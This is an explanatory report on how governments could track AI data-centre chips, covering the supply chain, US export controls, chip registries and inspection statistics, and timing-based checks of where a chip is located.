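# Monitoring the AI chip supply chain: registries, location checks and the thresholds that trigger scrutiny

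## How AI chips reach their users, and why governments want to count them

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI systems. Governments are concerned with the chips used in data centres, which are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and a few rivals. Companies that develop the most capable AI systems use tens of thousands of them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these chips, chiefly to keep them out of China, and researchers and legislators have proposed ways to track them after they are sold. A government could keep a registry of chips and their owners. It could use timing signals or inspectors to check that a chip is where its owner says it is. It could also scrutinize more closely any company that passes a set level of chips, computing power, spending, revenue or market value.

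How well monitoring might work depends a good deal on how companies make and sell the chips. A handful of firms make each chip, and some of them have no serious competitor, but a great many can be involved in selling it.

### From design to data centre

The supply chain for AI chips starts with the companies that design them. Nvidia, which owns no factories, has more than 80 per cent of the market for GPUs used in AI, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, which relies largely on figures from 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's nearest rival is AMD. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, mainly for their own data centres, and Huawei and other Chinese firms have begun to produce their own. Designers depend on specialised software, and three companies (Cadence, Synopsys and Arm) account for more than 60 per cent of that market. The designer sets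 the specifications that export law refers to, such as speed and memory bandwidth. If it also sells the finished chip, as Nvidia does, it has the first record of who bought it.

Chipmakers use light to print the design's circuit patterns onto silicon, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can produce and steer it. Nikon and Canon, the two other large lithography firms, have no working equivalent. ASML sends staff to maintain the machines in customers' plants, so it has good reason to know where each one is.

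The machines go to foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The OECD found that the largest foundry company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), held over 60 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking in 2024 and about 90 per cent of the most advanced part of it. TSMC's managers said that year that 99 per cent of AI chips used the company's technology. Samsung comes second. Intel has reportedly started large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States.

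A foundry knows how many wafers it has processed and who ordered them, but the named customer may be a front. Huawei, for example, obtained TSMC-made parts through shell companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, responded with the *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the 2025 rule requires a manufacturer to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer is approved or authorised or the manufacturer can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways a manufacturer can rebut that presumption.

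AI chips carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor to supply it with data quickly enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory, with SK Hynix alone supplying more than half. US controls have applied to exports of the memory as a separate part since December 2024. A packager then joins the processor and memory in one protective housing and tests the result. Specialists such as ASE and Amkor package chips for the industry at large, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly package their most advanced chips themselves. The due-diligence duties that BIS placed on foundries also apply to outside packagers.

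Up to this point, a few firms handle every chip. Manufacturers then fit the chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine. Dell and Supermicro sell such servers under their own names, and Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build them for others. Some servers go straight to a large customer. Others pass through distributors and resellers, who may sell to one another before anyone uses the machine. The paperwork consists of invoices, shipping documents and, when a server leaves the US, an electronic export filing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists that filing among exporters' standing obligations, which also include keeping records for five years.

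The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that the United States had no effective oversight of where AI chips went after export. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Many servers end up with cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have over 60 per cent of the world cloud market, according to OECD figures that cover all cloud services, not only AI. Oracle and the neoclouds have smaller shares. Neoclouds are companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda whose main business is renting out AI chips. Some firms build clusters for their own use, and governments fund a few for academic or military work. End users, such as a developer training a model or a bank running a chatbot, often rent chips rather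 than own them.

Cloud companies therefore hold the only detailed records of who uses which chips, and governments have started to ask for some of those records. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since November 2026 BIS has expected exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Every company in the supply chain knows its supplier and its customer, and some must report to a government, but these separate records do not together give the history of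 any one chip.

### FLOP, H100-equivalents and clusters

Comparing holdings of chips requires a common unit, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Researchers measure the work of training a model in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, reaches at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a thousand trillion operations per second, on the 16-bit numbers common in training. An H100-equivalent is that much computing power, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

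A cluster is a set of chips linked closely enough to work on one training run. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues mention one of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud division had announced. Its peak speed is 20,000 × 10¹⁵, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting, so suppose the cluster manages 40 per cent of its peak. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, and the run then comes to

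2 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A single H100 at the same pace would need nearly 5,000 years. 20,000 chips is no longer a large number. Based on a 2025 comparison by the Institute for Progress, Elon Musk's Colossus, then the biggest cluster, had around ten times as many.

US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores roughly 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. One of the limits in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, which matches 12 million divided by 16,000. The H200 counts the same as the H100 because its advantage lies in memory, which TPP leaves out. That omission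 can matter for chips such as Nvidia's H20, which is made for the Chinese market. The H20 is slow at training, but the Institute for Progress put it 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at running finished models.

### US export controls since October 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods and technologies need a licence to be exported from the United States or re-exported from another country, and it rules on licence applications. On 7 October 2022 it extended these controls to advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. Nvidia continued to sell China the H800, a modified H100, for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. BIS revised its rules in October 2023, in the *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and again in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025, at the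 end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026.

US policy towards China loosened for a time. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China, with the US government taking a 25 per cent cut, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of that class. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that shipments of a product to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to American users, and that an independent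 US laboratory would test each shipment. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened controls again. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places where most advanced chips need a licence. Congress may soon go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a means of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

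### The argument for monitoring

Export controls supply one motive for counting chips, since a seller who loses sight of the goods cannot tell whether they have ended up where the law forbids. The wider case concerns AI itself and would apply even if every chip stayed in the country that bought it. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, set out much of it in 2024. It rests on four premises:

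1. Developing and running frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, takes large numbers of advanced chips.
2. Few companies can make those chips.
3. An outside body can count the chips and find out where they are.
4. A regulator that knows who holds the chips can direct its scrutiny well.

The evidence that AI needs large numbers of chips is mostly historical. The computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew some 350 million times over in thirteen years, according to figures from the research group Epoch cited by Sastry and colleagues. Better chips account for only a small part of this growth. The performance that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, a 40- to 90-fold gain over the same thirteen years. Developers got most of the rest by buying more chips. They had reason to do so because researchers have found regularities,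 known as scaling laws, in which a model's errors fall smoothly as its size, its training data and the computation used to train it grow. Answering a popular model's customers also takes thousands of chips. However, training a model to a given standard takes less computation over time, which complicates any fixed threshold.

The other premises draw on four properties that Sastry and colleagues attribute to computing power. They compare it with the other inputs to an AI system (data, algorithms and human talent) and rate only computing power high on all four.

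Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they are bulky and use a lot of electricity. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers in a cluster of 20,000 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Such a site needs building permits and a grid connection, and it may show up in satellite images. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

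Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is also rival, meaning that capacity one customer is using is unavailable to anyone else. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and its original owner cannot take it back. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

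In the paper, "quantifiable" means that a regulator can put a number on it. Chips come in whole units with measurable speed, memory and bandwidth, which is why the calculation above took only a few lines. A regulator can't do the same calculation for the skill of a research team. The supply chain is concentrated, according to the paper, because Nvidia, TSMC and ASML dominate it. Newcomers cannot quickly change this, it adds, since extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nearly all the chips therefore pass through a few factories, where someone could record them at the start.

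If a law requires safety measures during the training of frontier models, a regulator can punish a breach only if it learns that the training took place, and the developer may not want to disclose it. A list of large chip holders narrows the search to those with enough chips to train such models. Sastry and colleagues call this use of computing power in policy visibility, and distinguish it from two others, steering who gets computing power (allocation) and denying it to rule-breakers (enforcement). They would exclude small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI from the scheme.

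The authors expect regulators to also monitor what people do with finished models, as they do with most products, but think this is insufficient for the gravest risks. Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did, and once the owner shares the model or a thief steals it, nobody can reliably say where it is in use. Governments already regulate the ingredients of some other dangerous technologies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with precursor chemicals.

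To act on a list of chip holders, a regulator needs a threshold, which is a level of some measured quantity such as chips held or money spent. It also needs a trigger, which is a rule for what follows when a company passes that level, such as a report, an audit or a licence. The regulator must also have the list itself, and an international registry of AI chips is one of the measures that Sastry and colleagues examine for supplying it.

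## Chip registries and chain of custody

A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who owns each one and where it should be. Each entry covers a single chip from manufacture to destruction. Existing sales, customs and licence records cover transactions, so a chip can go untracked between them.

A sales record covers one deal. Because chips may pass through server makers and resellers, the designer's accounts may not name the company that finally installs a chip, let alone one that buys it second-hand. A customs record covers a shipment that crosses a border and lists the type of goods, quantity and value. Statistics from these records can reveal unusual trade patterns, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites research that used them to identify countries through which firms evade export controls. Customs records do not show where a chip goes after it clears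 customs, and they omit chips that stay in one country. A licence file records what a government has allowed, including the exporter, buyer, quantity and stated use. The exporter may ship fewer chips than the licence permits, and chips that need no licence have no file.

To establish that a company holds 8,000 particular chips at a particular address today, a regulator would need a registry.

### Identifiers and hand-overs

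Every registry entry needs an identifier that stays with the chip. Makers often burn a serial number into the chip, which an inspector can read both physically and electronically (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). A determined owner could copy that number onto another device. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider basic serial numbers too weak against such an owner and point to two alternatives. One is a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. The registry's operator sends a random challenge, and only a device that holds the key can compute the right answer. The other is a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose response depends on tiny manufacturing irregularities that nobody can deliberately reproduce.

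Nvidia's H100 already ships with a key installed at the factory. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key would withstand an attack by a well-equipped state with physical access to the chip, and anyone who extracted it could make another device pass for the registered one. Ansari notes that the security of unclonable functions still needs research. Some researchers also propose logging serial numbers on a blockchain, which would make old entries hard to alter but wouldn't stop anyone from making a false entry.

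A chip's chain of custody is the documented record of each hand-over from its maker to its final owner, and of its scrapping. In Shavit's scheme it begins at the factory, where monitors count the chips coming off the production line, perhaps with cameras on the key machines. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with fine enough features. The wafers then go to packaging companies, which cut them into individual chips. There are more packaging companies than foundries, so Shavit wants secure transport at each step. If wafers or chips go missing, the last recorded holder is responsible for them, which gives every holder a reason to report a sale promptly.

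The registry also has to account for the defective chips on each wafer. Otherwise a factory could write off a good chip as faulty and sell it before it had a number.

Scher and Thiergart propose that owners and data-centre operators register their chips and sites with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale. Shavit also lists damage as a reason to update the entry. Such a registry could handle the main events in a chip's life as follows.

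| Event | Who reports | What changes in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Foundry and packager | New identifier, model and date; rejects listed separately |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer | Owner, address, date of hand-over |
| Installation | Owner or data-centre operator | Status, building, server |
| Repair | Owner and repairer | Temporary holder; any replacement chip has its own entry |
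| Failure | Owner | Status only; the owner still answers for the chip |
| Scrapping | Owner and recycler | Entry closes on proof of destruction |

With two reports on each sale, the regulator can match them and ask about any report that has no match. Reports of failed or scrapped chips need more care, since they are the easiest way to remove a working chip from the registry. An owner could report 500 chips as dead and then sell them, so the regulator would want to see the remains, or at least have a recycler it trusts read the identifiers before the chips are destroyed. Warranty replacements carry a similar risk, because if the repairer sends a new chip and the owner keeps using the old chip's entry, one chip is outside the registry.

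An auditor has to compare the registry entries with the hardware. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors ask for chips at random, check that each chip's number matches the registry and look for signs of tampering. A match also confirms that the owner has not resold the chip. The inspectors can visit the data centre, or the owner can send the chips to a neutral site, which may suit companies that do not want outsiders in their buildings. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and guarded exits where owners might move chips between visits. They also suggest comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw. This comparison works poorly where old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers, share a building. Signal-based location checks could replace some visits.

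### Shavit's chip directory

Shavit, at Harvard University, proposed a "chip-owner directory" to help catch companies or governments that train large AI models in breach of agreed rules. Under his proposal, software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random times, and the chip's owner would keep a full record of every training run. An inspector who found one fingerprint from a forbidden run could demand the matching record and establish the breach. An owner could try to avoid detection by training on chips the inspector didn't know about. The directory is meant to prevent this, and it also gives inspectors the list of chips from which they draw their sample.

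Because every large training run uses many chips, inspectors need to examine only a small share of an owner's chips. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. An owner of 100,000 H100s would face 771 inspections for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 60 for a run thirteen times larger, which occupies more of the chips. An owner of 10 million H100s would face about 77,000 for the smaller run and 6,000 for the larger.

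Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide scheme. He assumed a world several years ahead with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The real stock of chips is now approaching the 30 million H100-equivalents he assumed, and may have passed it.

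The staffing estimate depends on chips that reliably log their work and on a way to tell genuine training records from forged ones. Ansari still classes this kind of proof as a research problem in 2026. A government could keep the directory without either, but it would learn only who has the chips, not how they are used.

Shavit accepted that his proposal would leave some gaps. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023. Many lacked the security features the proposal required, and some might have been impossible to find. He would also have exempted the few data-centre chips that individuals buy.

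### A US registration requirement

A single government could start a registry without waiting for a treaty. Ahead of the 2024 US elections, the research group Convergence Analysis published *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, which considers how the United States might do so. The group expected such a policy to require chip companies to register the advanced chips they made and owners to report each transfer. It thought the registration requirement would be easy to enforce, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market and the government would deal with only two or three companies. American rules on the arms trade already impose similar duties on manufacturers and exporters.

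Transfers abroad are harder to register because the US government has no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to notify it when one sells to the other. It could expand the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad, and cut off companies that failed to report. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this as surveillance and overreach. It also found that BIS badly needed money that only Congress could provide, and thought Congress was too gridlocked to pass a registration law soon. The Chip Security Act has since come closer to passage than that forecast implied, but it covers only chips sent abroad and would not by itself create a registry of all chips.

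The group predicted that a global registry would quickly reduce smuggling. That seems plausible for resellers who need a steady supply from Nvidia and would fear losing it, but no trial supported the prediction. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of AI chips anywhere.

Dealing with only two or three vendors is no longer enough. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the TPUs that Google has kept mostly for itself equal almost 4 million H100s, about a fifth of the world total. Convergence Analysis recognized that most other designers rented out their chips instead of selling them. A registration duty that applied only to chips on sale would miss those kept in-house or rented out, so it would have to cover every company that orders AI chips from a foundry, which is still a small number of companies.

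### How soon a registry could work

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of an ownership and location registry as "high", meaning that they know of no major technical hurdle, and think it would take less than a year to design and set up. They give the same rating to forgery-resistant chip identities but estimate one to three years. These estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call this assumption very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures.

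Ansari uses a four-step scale that runs from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection and trade data analysis are on the first step. Registries are on the second, "near-term", because they need engineering work but no fundamental research. The two assessments are compatible because Scher and Thiergart estimate how fast a determined government could move, while Ansari estimates how far the technology has come. How many owners would report honestly is a separate and probably harder question.

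Older chips pose the main practical problem. Millions were in use by 2024, and a new registry would depend on owners to declare them. Scher and Thiergart expect new laws and the small number of chipmakers to help governments locate a significant fraction. Older chips also quickly become a smaller share of the total. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A registry that recorded only new chips from the start of that year would have covered about two-thirds of the stock by the end of the year. The remaining third would still have been several million H100-equivalents.

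### Balancing the count

The simplest test of a registry is to compare the number of chips made with the number accounted for. Suppose that factories have made 1,000,000 chips of one model. Owners have registered 930,000 as installed, another 40,000 are in transit and recyclers have scrapped 20,000. That leaves

1,000,000 − 930,000 − 40,000 − 20,000 = 10,000.

The 10,000 chips are 1 per cent of production, and late paperwork or a misread packing list could easily produce an error of that size. But the chips could also all be in one building. If they are H100s, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, half as much as Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster. Shavit's smaller example, the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, would take them about a month. Power use alone would not reveal the cluster, because its servers would draw some 13 megawatts before cooling, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of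 around 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts.

Leading developers now work on a far larger scale. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. But the same percentage error also amounts to more chips as the stock grows. The world total was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an error of one per cent in that total would be 200,000.

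If 10,000 chips were unaccounted for, an aggregate count would show only the size of the gap, leaving inspectors to guess the cause. A registry with an entry for each chip would also identify the missing chips and the last recorded holder of each. A gap caused by clerical errors would probably be spread over many holders and shrink as late reports came in. If three resellers accounted for most of the gap, an inspector would know to visit them first.

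Chips can be missing or misreported even when the balance is zero. If the records list 10,000 chips as both in transit and installed, the double count can hide 10,000 missing chips. The balance can also be zero when an owner reports working chips as scrapped. The arithmetic reveals only chips that nobody has accounted for, so finding false reports takes inspections.

### Random inspections

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the entries is false, so that the chip is not where its entry puts it. One random draw lands on a true entry with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* draws all do so with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

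1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of entries are false and inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false entry. The size of the registry hardly affects this chance as long as it is much larger than the sample. Among the 930,000 installed chips in the example, 1 per cent would be 9,300 false entries. Smaller frauds are harder to find. With 1,000 false entries, the chance falls to about 28 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 2,800 chips to bring it back to 95 per cent.

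Shavit's figures come from a version of the same formula. Solved for the number of draws, it reads

*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *f*),

where *p* is the chance of detection that the inspectors want. In his case *f* is the share of the owner's chips that took part in the forbidden run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved a fingerprint. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP that lasts 30 days needs about 3,800 H100s at full speed, or 3.8 per cent of a stock of 100,000. If each chip saves a fingerprint once in ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will have at least one after a month. That makes *f* about 3.6 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance of detection then takes just over 60 draws a month.

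The formula assumes that every chip in the registry is equally likely to be selected and that the owner cannot prepare for the inspection. An owner with a week's notice could borrow a chip from another site or give a spare one the right serial number. Travel costs also make it cheaper to check 100 chips at each of three data centres than one chip at each of 300, but if the false entries are all at a fourth site, the inspectors will find none. They would have to choose sites at random too, and visit enough of them.

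It also assumes that an inspector who draws a false entry recognises it. If forgeries get past the inspector half the time, it takes about 600 draws to reach 95 per cent. A single false entry may also be an honest mistake. In a registry where clerks get 1 per cent of addresses wrong, inspectors will find errors on nearly every round and will have to follow them up before they can tell whether anyone has diverted chips.

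Both calculations depend on a trustworthy count at the factory. If a plant makes 10,000 chips without recording them, they appear in neither the production total nor the list inspectors draw from, so the registry still balances and passes its inspections. Shavit therefore puts factory monitoring first and adds data-centre inspections as a second way to find chips missing from the directory.

### Nuclear material accounting

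Nuclear inspectors rely on the same kind of balance. At set intervals, a plant adds what it has received to its opening stock, subtracts what it has sent out and compares the result with a physical inventory. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Ansari likens a chip registry to this system, and Shavit also draws on the nuclear precedent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, so inspectors in both cases have to watch equipment with legitimate uses.

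Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, much of which is powder, liquid or gas that inspectors must weigh and sample. Each measurement has an error. In a plant that handles several tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of a fraction of one per cent can exceed the amount needed for a weapon, so inspectors may be unable to tell a theft from a measurement error. Like sealed fuel rods, chips come in whole, numbered units, so more careful work can in principle eliminate counting errors.

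Missing nuclear material is easier to find than missing chips, because inspectors can search for tiny radioactive traces on surfaces and around a site. Scher and Thiergart point out that a lost AI chip has no such signature and, from any distance, looks like other computer equipment. They conclude that governments should track chips from manufacture onwards and not count on finding secret data centres later. A chip registry therefore has to be more complete than a nuclear one, because inspectors have fewer ways to find what it misses.

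Ansari takes another lesson from the IAEA about how secure the chips must be. A government with a good laboratory can probably defeat the protections on any single chip, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive, and most methods leave physical marks. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that an inspector can find later. This standard works only if inspectors get to examine a random sample of chips, which again requires the registry.

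### Counting chips from outside

Without a registry, researchers have to infer the number of AI chips from company accounts. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, gives such estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch calculates them from revenue, prices and reported volumes, using earnings statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which has disclosed some totals to check them against, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. It converts chip counts to H100-equivalents by comparing peak speed on 8-bit numbers, though 16-bit numbers would give similar ratios in most cases.

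In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated global AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). By April, it put Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. These figures cover chips sold up to the end of 2025. If growth has continued at close to the earlier rate, the stock is now considerably larger.

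In most of the database's 90 per cent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. A median estimate of 1 million chips would have a range of roughly 700,000 to 1.4 million.

Estimating who owns the chips requires more guesswork. Epoch AI begins with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides this half among them using analysts' estimates, one of which was that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. It then compares the result with the companies' capital spending. For example, it estimated that Meta accounted for 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's fast-growing capital spending. Epoch AI thought this was unlikely, so it raised the share to about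 13 per cent.

By this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. A sizeable share falls under "Other", a category that includes many smaller holders and that Epoch AI cannot fully break down.

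The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leave out several things that a registry would contain. They attribute chips to companies rather than locations, and they omit smuggled chips and unsold stock. They count a chip as soon as the vendor books the sale, which may be months before anyone switches it on. The sales figures don't subtract chips that have gone out of service. The owner is also not necessarily the user, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power.

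This is good enough for questions such as whether Google has more chips than Meta, but far too coarse to reveal diversion. The confidence interval for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread 140 times the 10,000 chips missing in the example above. If governments set up a registry, they could still use outside estimates as a rough check on it. A registered total well below the bottom of the range would suggest that owners had failed to declare many of their chips.

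## Checking where a chip is

A registry entry gives the address where a chip should be. To check that it is there, a regulator can send an inspector, ask the owner for a signed statement, or time how long the chip takes to respond to a signal from a server at a known location. Timed signals can check thousands of chips without anyone travelling, but only an inspector can find a chip that is unplugged. Signed statements are the cheapest method, but they rely the most on the signer's honesty.

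### Inspections and attestations

As with any registry, inspectors would pick chips at random and read their identifiers. The Chip Security Act accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one way to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an owner could move hardware before the auditors arrived. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but random sampling does depend on surprise. The Commerce Department could still require unannounced visits in its regulations.

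An attestation, in the legal sense, is a company's signed statement that it can account for all its chips. It depends on the penalty for lying, so it is much more reliable from an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia than from a shell company that exists to buy one shipment and has almost nothing to lose.

Engineers also use "attestation" for a report that a chip produces about itself and signs with a secret key stored inside it. This cryptographic attestation can establish which chip is reporting without relying on the owner's word. Establishing where the chip is also requires measuring its location, and the usual proposal is to do this by timing.

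### The distance bound

The server sends the chip a random challenge, as in an identity check, and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since the challenge is new each time, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance. The server times both the start and the finish, so only its clock matters.

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200*t* km out and back, and the distance *d* to the chip is at most half of that:

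*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* km.

Over optical fibre, a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. A cautious regulator might prefer a limit that holds for any kind of link, which for the same reply is 1,500 km, because nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum.

The chip is usually much closer than the bound suggests, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Suppose a chip is 500 km away in a straight line but 700 km away by cable, and the equipment adds 3 milliseconds. The reply arrives after 7 + 3 = 10 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km. Every millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the bound. The server can reduce this error by sending many requests and using the fastest reply, since delays can only lengthen the round trip.

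Extra servers narrow the area. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds and one in Bangkok within 8, it lies within 1,000 km of the first and 800 km of the second. Because the cities are about 1,400 km apart, the two circles overlap in an area less than 400 km deep, centred on the Gulf of Thailand and southern Thailand.

These location checks assume that the chip's key is still secret, that its software is genuine and that the servers are where the regulator thinks they are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a warning, first reported by Tech Times, that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. It also notes that a location check cannot show who is using the chip, which matters when the owner rents it out.

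### Singapore and Hong Kong

It is easy to distinguish a chip in Singapore or southern Malaysia from one in mainland China. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory is the island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A signal from a Singapore server would take almost 20 milliseconds to reach a chip there and return through fibre, or about 13 at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and anywhere farther away.

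A chip in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, might be 30 km from the server, a round trip of 0.3 milliseconds for the signal. If the network and the signature add 5 milliseconds, the check shows only that the chip is within 530 km of the server. It cannot distinguish Johor from Singapore or detect a move between them, but it can still rule out China, which is much farther away.

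Telling Hong Kong from Shenzhen is much harder. Hong Kong's business district is less than 30 km from the border, so a chip just across it could in principle reply to a server there in under 0.3 milliseconds. A chip would have to reply faster than that to prove it was still in Hong Kong, and computing a signature alone can take that long. With the same 5 milliseconds of delay as in Johor, the circle of possible locations would include Shenzhen, Guangzhou and much of southern China.

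Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is slightly more than the distance from central Hong Kong to the border with mainland China. Placing servers closer to the chips improves accuracy only until fixed delays outweigh the signal's travel time.

US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so the border between Hong Kong and the mainland matters less to an American regulator than the geography suggests. Hanoi, which is within 150 km of China, may be a more relevant example. A chip there would have to respond to a local server in little more than a millisecond to show that it was not across the border.

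Timing from a distant server also cannot distinguish between two data centres in the same city. It can support a claim that a chip has not gone to China, but inspectors would still have to confirm the street address listed in a registry.

### When a chip does not answer

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server. A slow reply is weak evidence of where the chip is, since a congested network can delay an answer even from the next building. No reply is weaker evidence still, because the chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, cut off by a network fault, or kept off the internet by its owner for security.

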